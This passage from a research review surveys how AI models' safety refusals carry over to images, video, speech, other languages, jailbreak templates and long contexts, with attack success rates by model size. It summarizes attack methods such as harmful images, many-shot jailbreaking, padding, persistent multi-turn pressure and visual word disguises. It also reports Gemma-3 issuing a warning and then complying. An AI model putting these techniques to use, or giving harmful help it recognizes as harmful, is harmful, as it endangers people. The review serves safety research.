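A language model that accepts pictures is usually a text model with extra parts attached. An encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a small trained network called a projector converts them into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of the kind the model uses for words. The model then reads these together with the vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the user's text, as a single sequence:

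$$[v_1, \dots, v_m, e_1, \dots, e_n].$$

For video, the encoder processes a series of frames. Speech models often have a similar design. According to *AUDITA* (2026), Qwen2-Audio combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with an audio encoder based on the speech-recognition system Whisper.

Training the projector teaches the model to understand pictures, but doesn't specifically train it to represent a harmful picture in the same way as a harmful sentence. Safety training on text changes how the model responds to the representations that text produces. A model can therefore learn to understand pictures without learning when to refuse them, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. Greater size could help or hurt for the same reasons as with unfamiliar languages.

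### Harmful image-text pairs in ten languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varied both the language and the source of the harm, using 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. In 51,000 pairs, the text is harmful and the picture is a harmless related scene, such as an ordinary office for a question about fraud. In the other 49,440, the text looks fairly innocent and the harm is in the image, which may be a picture, written words or both. The main test covered 11 open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

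Even a harmless picture weakened refusal. For three of the models, Shi and colleagues took the pairs with harmful text and removed the picture or replaced it with visual noise. In English and Chinese, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 19.1% with text alone, 34.4% with noise and 43.8% with the original picture. In the other eight languages, the rates were 28.2%, 36.3% and 47.9%. The rates for text alone may be artificially low, because many of the requests refer to the removed picture. But noise doesn't supply the missing content either, and it still raised the ASR.

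### Qwen models by size and generation

Seven of the 11 models come from three generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL family. The table averages results across the model sizes in each generation. Its last four columns cover only the pairs with harmful text.

| Generation | ASR, all pairs | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B) | 53.84% | 67.77% | 70.27% | 2.5 | 0.12 |
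| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | 46.50% | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B) | 31.27% | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 | 0.58 |

The ASR fell in every language group, but it fell much faster in English and Chinese. Lower starting rates do not explain the growing gap, because it also grew in log-odds. For Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the calculations are

$$\ln\frac{0.7027}{0.2973} - \ln\frac{0.6777}{0.3223} \approx 0.12, \qquad \ln\frac{0.3570}{0.6430} - \ln\frac{0.2379}{0.7621} \approx 0.58.$$

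Asking in one of the other eight languages multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.1 for Qwen2-VL and 1.8 for Qwen3-VL. With a second judge, the multiplier rose similarly, from about 1.2 to 1.9. All three generations refused less than 2% of harmless requests, so the newer models did not become safer by refusing everything.

The models averaged 4.5, 5.0 and 4.7 billion parameters in the three generations, so almost all of these changes must come from differences in design and training rather than size. Size did matter within Qwen2.5-VL, where overall ASR fell from 54.79% at 3 billion parameters to 38.21% at 7 billion, a drop of 0.67 in log-odds.

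Size had a smaller effect in Qwen2-VL. Shi and colleagues report separate results for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the figures here for the 2-billion-parameter model are calculated from the averages. The overall attack success rate fell only from about 56% in the smaller model to 52% in the larger one. On harmful text, it fell from 73.6% to 62.0% in English and Chinese, and from 73.9% to 66.6% in the other languages. The gap between the two language groups grew from 0.4 to 4.6 points, or from 0.02 to 0.20 in log-odds, within a single model generation.

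The gap between languages differed sharply between two larger models. Qwen3-VL-32B had an ASR of 14.3% on harmful text in English and Chinese and 34.7% in the other languages, a gap of 20.3 points (1.15 in log-odds). The 34.7% rate is almost the same as the average for the smaller Qwen3-VL models, so nearly all the benefit of the larger model was in English and Chinese. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the gap was only 2.8 points (0.15 in log-odds), smaller than the average for its smaller relatives. The published rates for these two models are consistent with a sample of only 3,000 pairs, which would give the 2.8-point gap a margin of error of at least five points, but the 20.3-point gap is too large to be due to sampling error.

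The eight other languages include French, German, Japanese and Spanish, which most studies count as high-resource, so a shortage of training text does not seem to fully explain the gap. Another possible explanation, which was not tested here, is that Qwen's developers concentrated their safety training on English and Chinese.

### When the harm is in the image

For harmful images, the language gap was initially reversed. Qwen2-VL had an attack success rate of 43.6% in English and Chinese and 35.9% in the other languages. The rates were almost equal for Qwen2.5-VL, while Qwen3-VL had a rate of 26.4% in English and Chinese and 29.8% in the other languages.

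Shi and colleagues suggest that models seemed safer in the other languages partly because they understood the images less well there. In one example, a model gave a harmful answer to an English request but misread the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant reply. Across the 11 models, the ASR was also higher when words made the harm easier to recognize. It averaged 21.2% for pictures alone, 35.5% for written words and 40.1% for both.

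Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the gap shifted by 0.50 in log-odds for harmful images and 0.46 for harmful text. A common cause, such as safety training that worked best in English and Chinese, could account for most of both shifts. Better understanding in newer models could also explain why the gap reversed, if poor understanding had been hiding unsafe behaviour. Shi and colleagues did not measure understanding separately, but if models had mainly become better at reading images in the other languages, we would expect a much larger shift for images.

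Increasing Qwen2-VL from 2 to 7 billion parameters did not make it safer on harmful images. The attack success rate stayed at about 44% in English and Chinese and rose slightly, from 35.4% to 36.3%, in the other languages. The larger model may have understood more of the images and also refused a larger share of those it understood, with the two effects cancelling out. Alternatively, its better refusal of harmful text may not have extended to images.

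### Refusing in words but not in coordinates

Some models can answer a question about a picture with the coordinates of a point or box, which other software can use to click a button or direct a robot. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models the same harmful questions twice, once for an answer in words and once for a location. Their 15,401 questions covered direct harm, social stereotypes and physical safety around robots.

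| | Refusal, answer in words | Refusal, location |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Robot safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less often when asked for a location. The tested versions of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have 8 billion parameters, and VisionReasoner has 7 billion. The sizes of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are undisclosed, so the study cannot show whether this drop is smaller in larger models.

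Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. When all the safety examples asked for answers in words, the refusal rate on requests for such answers rose from 78.0% to 86.5% for direct harm and from 45.7% to 63.4% for robot safety, but the refusal rate on requests for locations fell to 3% or less in all three areas. Safety examples that asked for locations worked much better, raising the refusal rate to at least 71% on requests for locations and at least 85% on requests for answers in words.

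The first version learned from only 20 refusals and the second from 100, although 20 were evidently enough to affect answers in words. Both versions also learned from 1,548 ordinary requests for locations, all answered with coordinates. The first version saw no refusals of location requests, so these examples may have taught it always to give a location. The experiment therefore shows that learning to refuse in words did not prevent this effect, but not how far refusal would have carried over to location requests without these examples.

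VisionReasoner-7B also writes out its reasoning. On the stereotype questions, this reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but the final answer still gave a location more than 99% of the time.

Refusal carried over better when only the input changed and the model still answered in words. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on a text-only set of safety preferences. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 15.6% to 5.7% on text, from 62.3% to 40.5% when an image contained the harmful words, and from 49.8% to 26.8% when a voice spoke them. Pan and colleagues consider this poor transfer, because the training closed 48% of the distance to a perfect safety score on text but only 25% on images and 37% on speech. However, the log-odds of a successful attack fell by 1.12 on text, 0.89 on images and 0.99 on speech, so most of the effect carried over. Training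 on a second text-only set carried over less well.

The remaining attack success rate of 40.5% on images is far too high. Training on image-text examples reduced it to 13.6%, and also did better than text-only training on speech inputs (16.9%).

### Video

Researchers have compared several model families at different sizes on video. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,132 short videos with two requests. One states the harmful aim in words, while the other replaces the harmful words with a reference to something in the video.

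| Smaller → larger model | ASR, harm in text | ASR, harm in video | Log-odds shift, text to video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B → 72B | 51.3% → 44.6% | 78.9% → 83.3% | 1.27 → 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B → 72B | 35.2% → 41.3% | 68.7% → 74.0% | 1.40 → 1.40 |
| InternVL2.5 8B → 78B | 29.5% → 28.4% | 67.8% → 68.0% | 1.62 → 1.68 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B → 72B | 77.7% → 67.0% | 84.5% → 79.9% | 0.45 → 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B → 72B | 55.7% → 61.4% | 79.2% → 80.7% | 1.11 → 0.97 |

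The larger model had the lower ASR in three of the five families when the harm was in the text, but only in LLaVA-Video when the harm was in the video. The log-odds shift grew clearly with model size in two families, changed little in two others and fell slightly in LLaVA-OneVision.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models comply more often, even when a request implies harm, because they are better at following complex instructions. Larger models may also be better at understanding what the video shows. The study did not test comprehension separately, so its results do not show whether these abilities or weaker refusal explain the higher compliance.

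The ranking of sizes also depends heavily on the test. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined harmful requests with videos of one to four short clips. When the request was in the text, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-VL was 61.9% at 7 billion parameters, 78.2% at 32 billion and 51.2% at 72 billion. In Liu and colleagues' test of harmful text, the 32-billion model was the safest of the three (31.9%) and the 72-billion model the least safe. On the still images in Lingua-SafetyBench, the 72-billion model again did much better than the smaller ones. A single video test is therefore poor evidence of how size affects safety in this family.

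Kang and colleagues also found mixed results in newer model families. When the request was in the text, the larger model was less safe in both Qwen3-VL (62.2% at 32 billion parameters, against 56.2% at 8 billion) and InternVL3.5 (60.7% at 38 billion, against 51.5% at 8 billion). When the request appeared as writing in the video, the larger Qwen3-VL model was safer (65.4% against 72.6%), and the two InternVL3.5 models were nearly equal. Other video studies do not vary size. The six models in *V-DEAL* (2026), for example, all have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

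### Speech and combined media

Few studies compare speech safety across model sizes, and basic safety testing is also scarce. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 models that accept speech and found documented safety evaluations for only 11. It then tested eight models with recordings of real people in five languages. On average, 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. These results provide little evidence about scale because no two of the eight models have known sizes and come from the same generation of one family.

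Speech models can also seem safe because they misunderstand a request. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its responses were what *RedVox* calls "safe by accident", meaning they were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) found that the weakest models did better when a transcript replaced the audio, which suggests that they understood raw speech poorly.

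Refusal appears to carry over fairly well from text to speech when the harm is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. But the models often failed when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, as when a child's voice asked how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The best models did not act on the child's voice, although they could usually identify it when asked directly and responded appropriately when the text said that the speaker was a child.

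Speech weakened refusal in Qwen2-Audio. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), the model failed to refuse 1.0% of harmful requests in text and an average of 5.0% in speech. The speech rate ranged from 3.0% to 6.9% depending on the speaker's emotion. The average rate in speech was five times the rate in text, an increase of four percentage points, or about 1.7 in log-odds.

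The clearest comparison of sizes comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, video and audio. Pan and colleagues tested the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, along with the newer Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. A model can appear safe because it misunderstood the input, so they first asked each model a harmless question about the input and counted only inputs it described correctly. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on those inputs.

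| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media | Log-odds shift, one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen2.5-Omni model was safer in every condition, but combining media reduced its safety more, by 15.1 points compared with 11.0 for the smaller model. Poor comprehension in the smaller model probably does not explain this difference, because the test excluded inputs that a model did not understand. However, the larger model may have understood more of the difficult inputs, so the two models' rates may cover somewhat different requests.

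*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how well the same two model sizes understood safety risks in video when the user's question was in text or synthetic speech. Switching from text to speech lowered the smaller model's score from 33.7% to 31.2% but raised the larger one's from 43.3% to 46.9%. In this family, the larger model's understanding of risk held up better when the input changed, while its advantage in refusing harmful requests shrank in the other study. The two studies changed the input in different ways, so a proper test would measure understanding and refusal on the same requests.

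## Rewording, encoding and jailbreak templates

Users can also make a request in plain English text look unfamiliar to a model by rewording it, encoding it or putting it inside a jailbreak template, a ready-made text meant to stop models from refusing. Templates circulate publicly, so researchers can give the same ones to models of every size. Two early studies of such attacks reached different conclusions about whether size helps.

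### An early disagreement about size

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic's models behave badly, a practice called red-teaming. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Among those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, larger models gave less harmful answers. Models without RLHF showed no clear trend with size.

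The RLHF result depends on scores from a preference model, which rates how harmless an answer is. Ganguli and colleagues had trained the RLHF models with the same kind of preference model, so those models had learned to raise the scores later used to measure their safety. Each RLHF model also learned from a preference model of its own size, so the larger ones may simply have had better feedback. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, although people often disagreed about what counted as a success.

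*HarmBench* (2024) found no link between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but robustness differed greatly between families. It counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the answer is wrong, so a weak model is rarely scored as safe just because it answers badly. Copyright requests were an exception, because a reply counted only if it contained the protected text. The largest models failed more often on these requests, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

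The same data include ASRs for plain requests and for templates written by people, so the log-odds shift between the two can be calculated. The table leaves out Llama 2, which almost never failed on either.

| Smaller → larger model | ASR, plain | ASR, templates | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B → 72B | 7.0% → 8.5% | 28.4% → 42.2% | 1.66 → 2.06 |
| Baichuan 2 7B → 13B | 14.0% → 12.5% | 31.2% → 36.7% | 1.02 → 1.40 |
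| Vicuna 7B → 13B | 21.5% → 13.5% | 47.5% → 46.9% | 1.20 → 1.73 |
| Koala 7B → 13B | 49.5% → 29.5% | 31.6% → 39.8% | −0.75 → 0.46 |
| Orca 2 7B → 13B | 41.0% → 44.0% | 51.9% → 54.1% | 0.44 → 0.41 |

Templates had a larger effect on the larger model in four of the five families. But most of the pairs compared differ in size by less than a factor of two, and the result depends on the attack. An automated attack that evolves its own templates succeeded 62.5% of the time against the smallest Qwen model and 31.5% against the largest. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and safety training has changed a lot since then.

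### The same requests, plain and in templates

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested a much wider range of model sizes. The twelve models include one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. Each received 400 harmful requests in plain form, then the same requests inside published templates. The table covers the ten models with known sizes. A reply is unclear if it neither clearly refuses nor clearly complies.

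| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, templates | Shift gap, points | Log-odds shift | Unclear replies, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 | 17.4% |
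| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 2.23 | 21.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 | 9.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 2.01 | 0.8% |

In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models failed less often on both kinds of input, and the shift gap shrank by more than two thirds. The log-odds shift varied much less, from 1.7 to 2.9 across all twelve models, so templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 6 to 18 at every size.

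The gap is smaller in large models mostly because they start from a lower attack success rate (ASR). If templates had multiplied the odds of a successful attack on Qwen2.5-72B by 18, as they did for Qwen2.5-0.5B, its ASR would have risen from 1.8% to about 25%, still far below the smaller model's 70.8%. Its actual ASR with templates was 12.6%, so they may also have affected it somewhat less.

It is uncertain whether templates affect large models less. A rate of 1.8% is only about seven harmful answers in 400, so a few mistakes by the judge could change the shift considerably. Pal corrected for such mistakes by assuming that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The correction halves the 72-billion-parameter model's plain ASR to 0.9% but leaves its ASR in templates at 13%, so its log-odds shift rises from 2.06 to 2.80. The 7-billion-parameter model's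 shift rises only to 2.60, below the largest model's. Before the correction, the average shift was 2.33 for the six smaller models and 2.00 for the six larger ones. After it, the averages were 2.59 and 2.56. The assumed error rates are illustrative. If the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless answers, false alarms could account for all the harmful answers that the safest models seemed to give to plain requests.

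The models ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as on jailbreak templates (a correlation of 0.96). A developer could therefore use plain requests to choose between these models, but the results would badly underestimate how often each model fails when a request is put inside a template.

### How much of the improvement comes from size

Judge errors probably had the largest effect on the small models' ASR with templates, because those models gave the most unclear replies. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the judge was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B but only 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

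As a harsh check, Pal therefore subtracted every unclear reply from the ASR, as if the judge had wrongly counted all of them as harmful. From smallest to largest model, the rates became 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2% for Qwen, and 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3% for Llama. The largest model in each family was still much safer, but the difference between the two smaller Qwen models almost disappeared.

The remaining gap is mainly between models that Pal ran in different ways. The models with up to 7 billion parameters ran locally in a compressed form, while the larger ones ran on hosting services, which may add filters. The models also used different rules for choosing each token. Pal did not run a matched test of one model both ways.

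Another part of the study comes close to such a test. Pal ran Qwen2.5-7B through a hosting service to see whether a user's apparent location matters, and detected no effect. These runs used templates from only one of the two collections in the main test. Qwen's ASR averaged 48% across five cities, close to the 51% it had locally. DeepSeek-V3, tested through the same service, averaged 12%. How the models were run therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between small and large ones.

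Differences in safety training are harder to rule out, because the larger models may have had more of it and the Llama comparison mixes two generations. Larger models also do not always show this improvement. *HarmBench* found that the ASR with templates rose from 28.4% to 42.2% between 7 and 72 billion parameters in the first Qwen generation, but Pal found that it fell from 51.2% to 12.6% over the same range of sizes in Qwen2.5. The range therefore cannot explain why the two studies disagree, though they also used different templates and judges.

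Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini also fits the size trend poorly. At 3.8 billion parameters it is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B, but its ASR in templates was less than half as high. Pal writes that this lead disappears once unclear replies are subtracted, but most of it remains in the published figures, with Phi-3.5-mini at 16.2% and the other small models between 36% and 44%. Phi-3.5-mini was also the only local model that always chose the most likely next token, which may have lowered its ASR. When both ran through the hosting service, it still had a lower ASR than the larger Qwen2.5-7B (30% against 48%).

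One possible reason is that templates bring a model's activations for refusal and compliance closer together. Pal measured the distance between them, in units of their spread, in two of the models. Templates reduced it from 6.8 to 4.0 in Phi-3.5-mini and from 1.6 to 0.4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the two became almost indistinguishable. The models come from different families and Phi is almost eight times the size of Qwen, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

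Mixtral-8x7B was less safe than its 47 billion parameters would suggest. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 13 billion, for each token. By that count, it falls between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models in both size and ASR. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model and was among the safest, so the design itself is unlikely to be the problem. Mixtral is also the oldest model in the test.

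Other research on small models partly supports the trend. Pal cites Yi and colleagues (2025), who found that most small models are less safe than large ones and that safety is more closely related to size under jailbreaks than on plain requests. The benefit of size likewise depended on the task and the attack in the training experiments by Howe and colleagues.

### A family that became less safe

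*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma-3 family. The researchers generated new harmful requests, many from records of real AI incidents, and reworded about half of the final set. The models could not have seen these exact requests in training. The researchers also tested the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.

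| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Factual answers correct, when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 45.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% | 85.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2.9% | 21.8% | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.6% | 12.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.4% | 21.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9% | 16.1% | 89.6% |
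| Qwen3.5 122B | 1.1% | 16.4% | 90.6% |

The small Gemma-3 models could be safer because they refuse more, or merely because they are less able to give a harmful answer. Some evidence supports each explanation. The smallest model refused more harmless requests. On a set of older tests, it refused 15.7% of them, compared with 5.4% for the largest. It also had much less knowledge. In one published pair of replies, the smallest model gave only general advice, which the judge counted as safe, while the largest gave detailed harmful advice. In another, the smallest refused outright and the largest complied.

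Neither explanation fits the increase from 4 to 12 billion parameters well. The share of unsafe answers almost doubled, although both models refused 0.4% of the harmless requests and factual accuracy rose only from 74% to 83%. But factual accuracy is a crude measure of a model's ability to give a harmful answer. Separate rates of refusals, harmless attempts and harmful answers at each model size would settle the question better.

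Deniz and colleagues read responses to another set of requests and found that the largest Gemma-3 model often began with an ethical warning, then gave the harmful content in full. In these cases, the model apparently recognized the harm and complied anyway. If this pattern is common, greater size made Gemma-3 better at recognizing harm but no more likely to refuse, as Soares's side of the dispute over alignment and capabilities would expect.

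The larger gpt-oss model gave fewer unsafe answers than the smaller one and also refused fewer harmless requests, as we would expect if larger models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen3.5, the share of unsafe answers was already near zero at 4 billion parameters, which left little room for improvement.

The study reports two different safe rates for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, 13.5% in a table comparing two judges and 85.5% in the main results, and does not explain the difference. The percentages for each category of harm also imply that the Gemma-3 models received different requests than the other model families did, though all four Gemma-3 sizes apparently received the same ones. Comparing Gemma-3 sizes with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing Gemma-3 with gpt-oss or Qwen3.5.

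Deniz and colleagues measured failure after rewording, but they did not pair each new request with a plain version, so their results don't give the shift gap. A public leaderboard gives the smallest and largest Gemma-3 models almost equal safety scores on older tests (93.3% and 92.2%). However, those scores average refusal tests with tests for harmful language in a model's output. Across models, the combined score had almost no correlation with safety on the new requests ($-0.02$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$), while the score on refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67.

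### Formats that only some models can read

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, studied requests that keep their meaning but change their structure. Let $M$ pair each input $x$ with an input of the same meaning in another structure, and let $S$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A model's safety generalizes across the pairing if, for every input in either structure,

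$$S(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; S(M(x)) = 1.$$

This is a stricter standard than a shift gap of zero. If a model fails on ten requests in one structure and on ten different requests in the other, its attack success rate is the same in both, but its safety has not carried over for any of those twenty requests. Broomfield and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sent the same text in one message or spread it over several. The average attack success rates across models were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. Chance may account for some of these differences, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same input.

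The study also shows that a model can seem safe because it doesn't understand an instruction. Broomfield and colleagues wrote harmful instructions in English, Welsh and Tamil and presented them as text or as writing in images. Models understood about 45% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions as text but under 3% in images. Image attacks succeeded 22.4% of the time in English and 8.6% in the other two languages.

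The effect of size is less clear, partly because the developers have not published the sizes of these models. GPT-4o and the presumably smaller GPT-4o mini had similar ASRs on plain English text (10% and 9%). When the instruction was split across several images, GPT-4o's ASR rose to 37% and GPT-4o mini's fell to 2%. The smaller model may have been unable to combine the parts. But when the instruction was in a single image, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had an ASR of 23%, compared with 72% for the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash. If both models could read the image, the difference would come from how often they refused.

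These rates are out of date because they come from 2024 models. But with any new format, ASR could still follow the pattern described earlier, rising with model size until models can read the format and then levelling off or falling.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested five distilled DeepSeek models, which learned by imitating a larger model. When requests were put in jailbreak templates, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 30.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 39.1% at 7 billion, then stayed between 41% and 42% up to 32 billion. The ASR for plain requests rose in almost the same way, from 34.4% to about 41%, so the templates made little difference at any size. The rise may have occurred because the larger models were better able to answer, and Wu and colleagues think these models had limited safety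 training.

The trend was less regular for an attack that disguises words visually, which the model must then decode. It succeeded 32.8% of the time against the smallest model, 27.4% at 8 billion parameters and 45.0% against the largest. This fits the idea that a model must be able to read a disguise before the attack can work, but greater vulnerability does not always depend on reading. The token-search attack GCG, which adds text that often has no meaning to decode, succeeded 33.4% of the time against the smallest model and 55.3% against the largest.

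A model's ability to read an unfamiliar format can also help to protect it. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, and blocked the original if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. This cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could evidently refuse many of the harmful requests once they were in a familiar form. The defence works only if the model doing the rewriting understands the input, so Broomfield and colleagues recommend using one at least as capable as the model it protects.

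## Long contexts, tool use and extended reasoning

Most safety training uses short chats, in which a user asks for something and the model answers or refuses. Models now also read hundreds of pages at once, operate other software and write long chains of reasoning before they reply. These are context shifts, meaning that the setting differs from safety training even when the harmful request is in plain English.

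### Examples in the context

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly can override a model's refusals. The probability $P$ of a given harmful answer after $n$ examples roughly followed a power law,

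$$-\ln P = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

A larger $C$ means the answer starts out less likely, and a larger $\alpha$ means the model learns faster from examples. Larger models tended to learn faster, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability.

Suppose a small model has $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, while a large one has $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. After one example, the probability of the harmful answer is 1.8% for the small model and 0.03% for the large one. After 256 examples, the probabilities are 47% and 75% respectively. The large model is safer up to about ten examples and less safe beyond that, so a test with short inputs would give the wrong ranking for long ones.

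*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B, but the trend with model size is much less clear in newer models. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested two model families, first with up to 512 examples and then with the context filled. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one topic.

| Model | No examples | 32 examples | 512 examples | Full context |
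|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.2% | 74.8% | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 36.8% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.0% | 42.0% | 2.0% | 78.0% |

The largest Qwen model was almost immune, while the largest Llama model was far more vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter one. Attack success rates also varied erratically with the number of examples. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 42% with 32 examples and 0% with 64, which is hard to explain as smooth learning from context.

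The success rate against Llama-3.1-8B stayed at or below 4% for every number of examples, although the power law holds for this model. Both findings can be true because a harmful answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare to show up in a small test. OpenAI's early reasoning models also resisted this kind of input fairly well. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates below 5% for o1-preview and o1-mini on harmful requests, and up to 25% when the requests were in the past tense.

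Bad examples could also make a model misbehave in ways they don't demonstrate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found little of this in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. After eight examples, between 0% and 2.7% of answers were misaligned, and the largest model stayed at 0% even after 128 examples.

### Long documents and conversations

Surrounding a harmful passage with a lot of harmless text can weaken safety. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, and found that the share of unsafe material they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. With harmless filler, detection fell from 76% to 25%. When repeated copies of the harmful passage filled the space instead, detection was still about 68% at the greatest length, so most of the loss came from diluting the harmful passage. Guard models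 do not answer users, so a chat model's refusals might behave differently.

Models can also become less likely to refuse when a user persists over many turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. Earlier concessions stay in the context and may make later ones more likely, although the study could not isolate that cause.

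Models do not always refuse less as the context gets longer. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests that take several steps with simulated tools. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high. OpenAI and xAI have not published these models' sizes, so the results show that padding can raise or lower refusal depending on the model, but not whether size explains the difference.

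GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have little to do with safety, because its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. Newer models show a similar pattern on questions that contain a false assumption. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the share of such questions that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens of context to 89.6% with 128,000. Neither result would show that safety training transfers better if the model had just stopped following the task.

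### Refusing in chat and refusing to act

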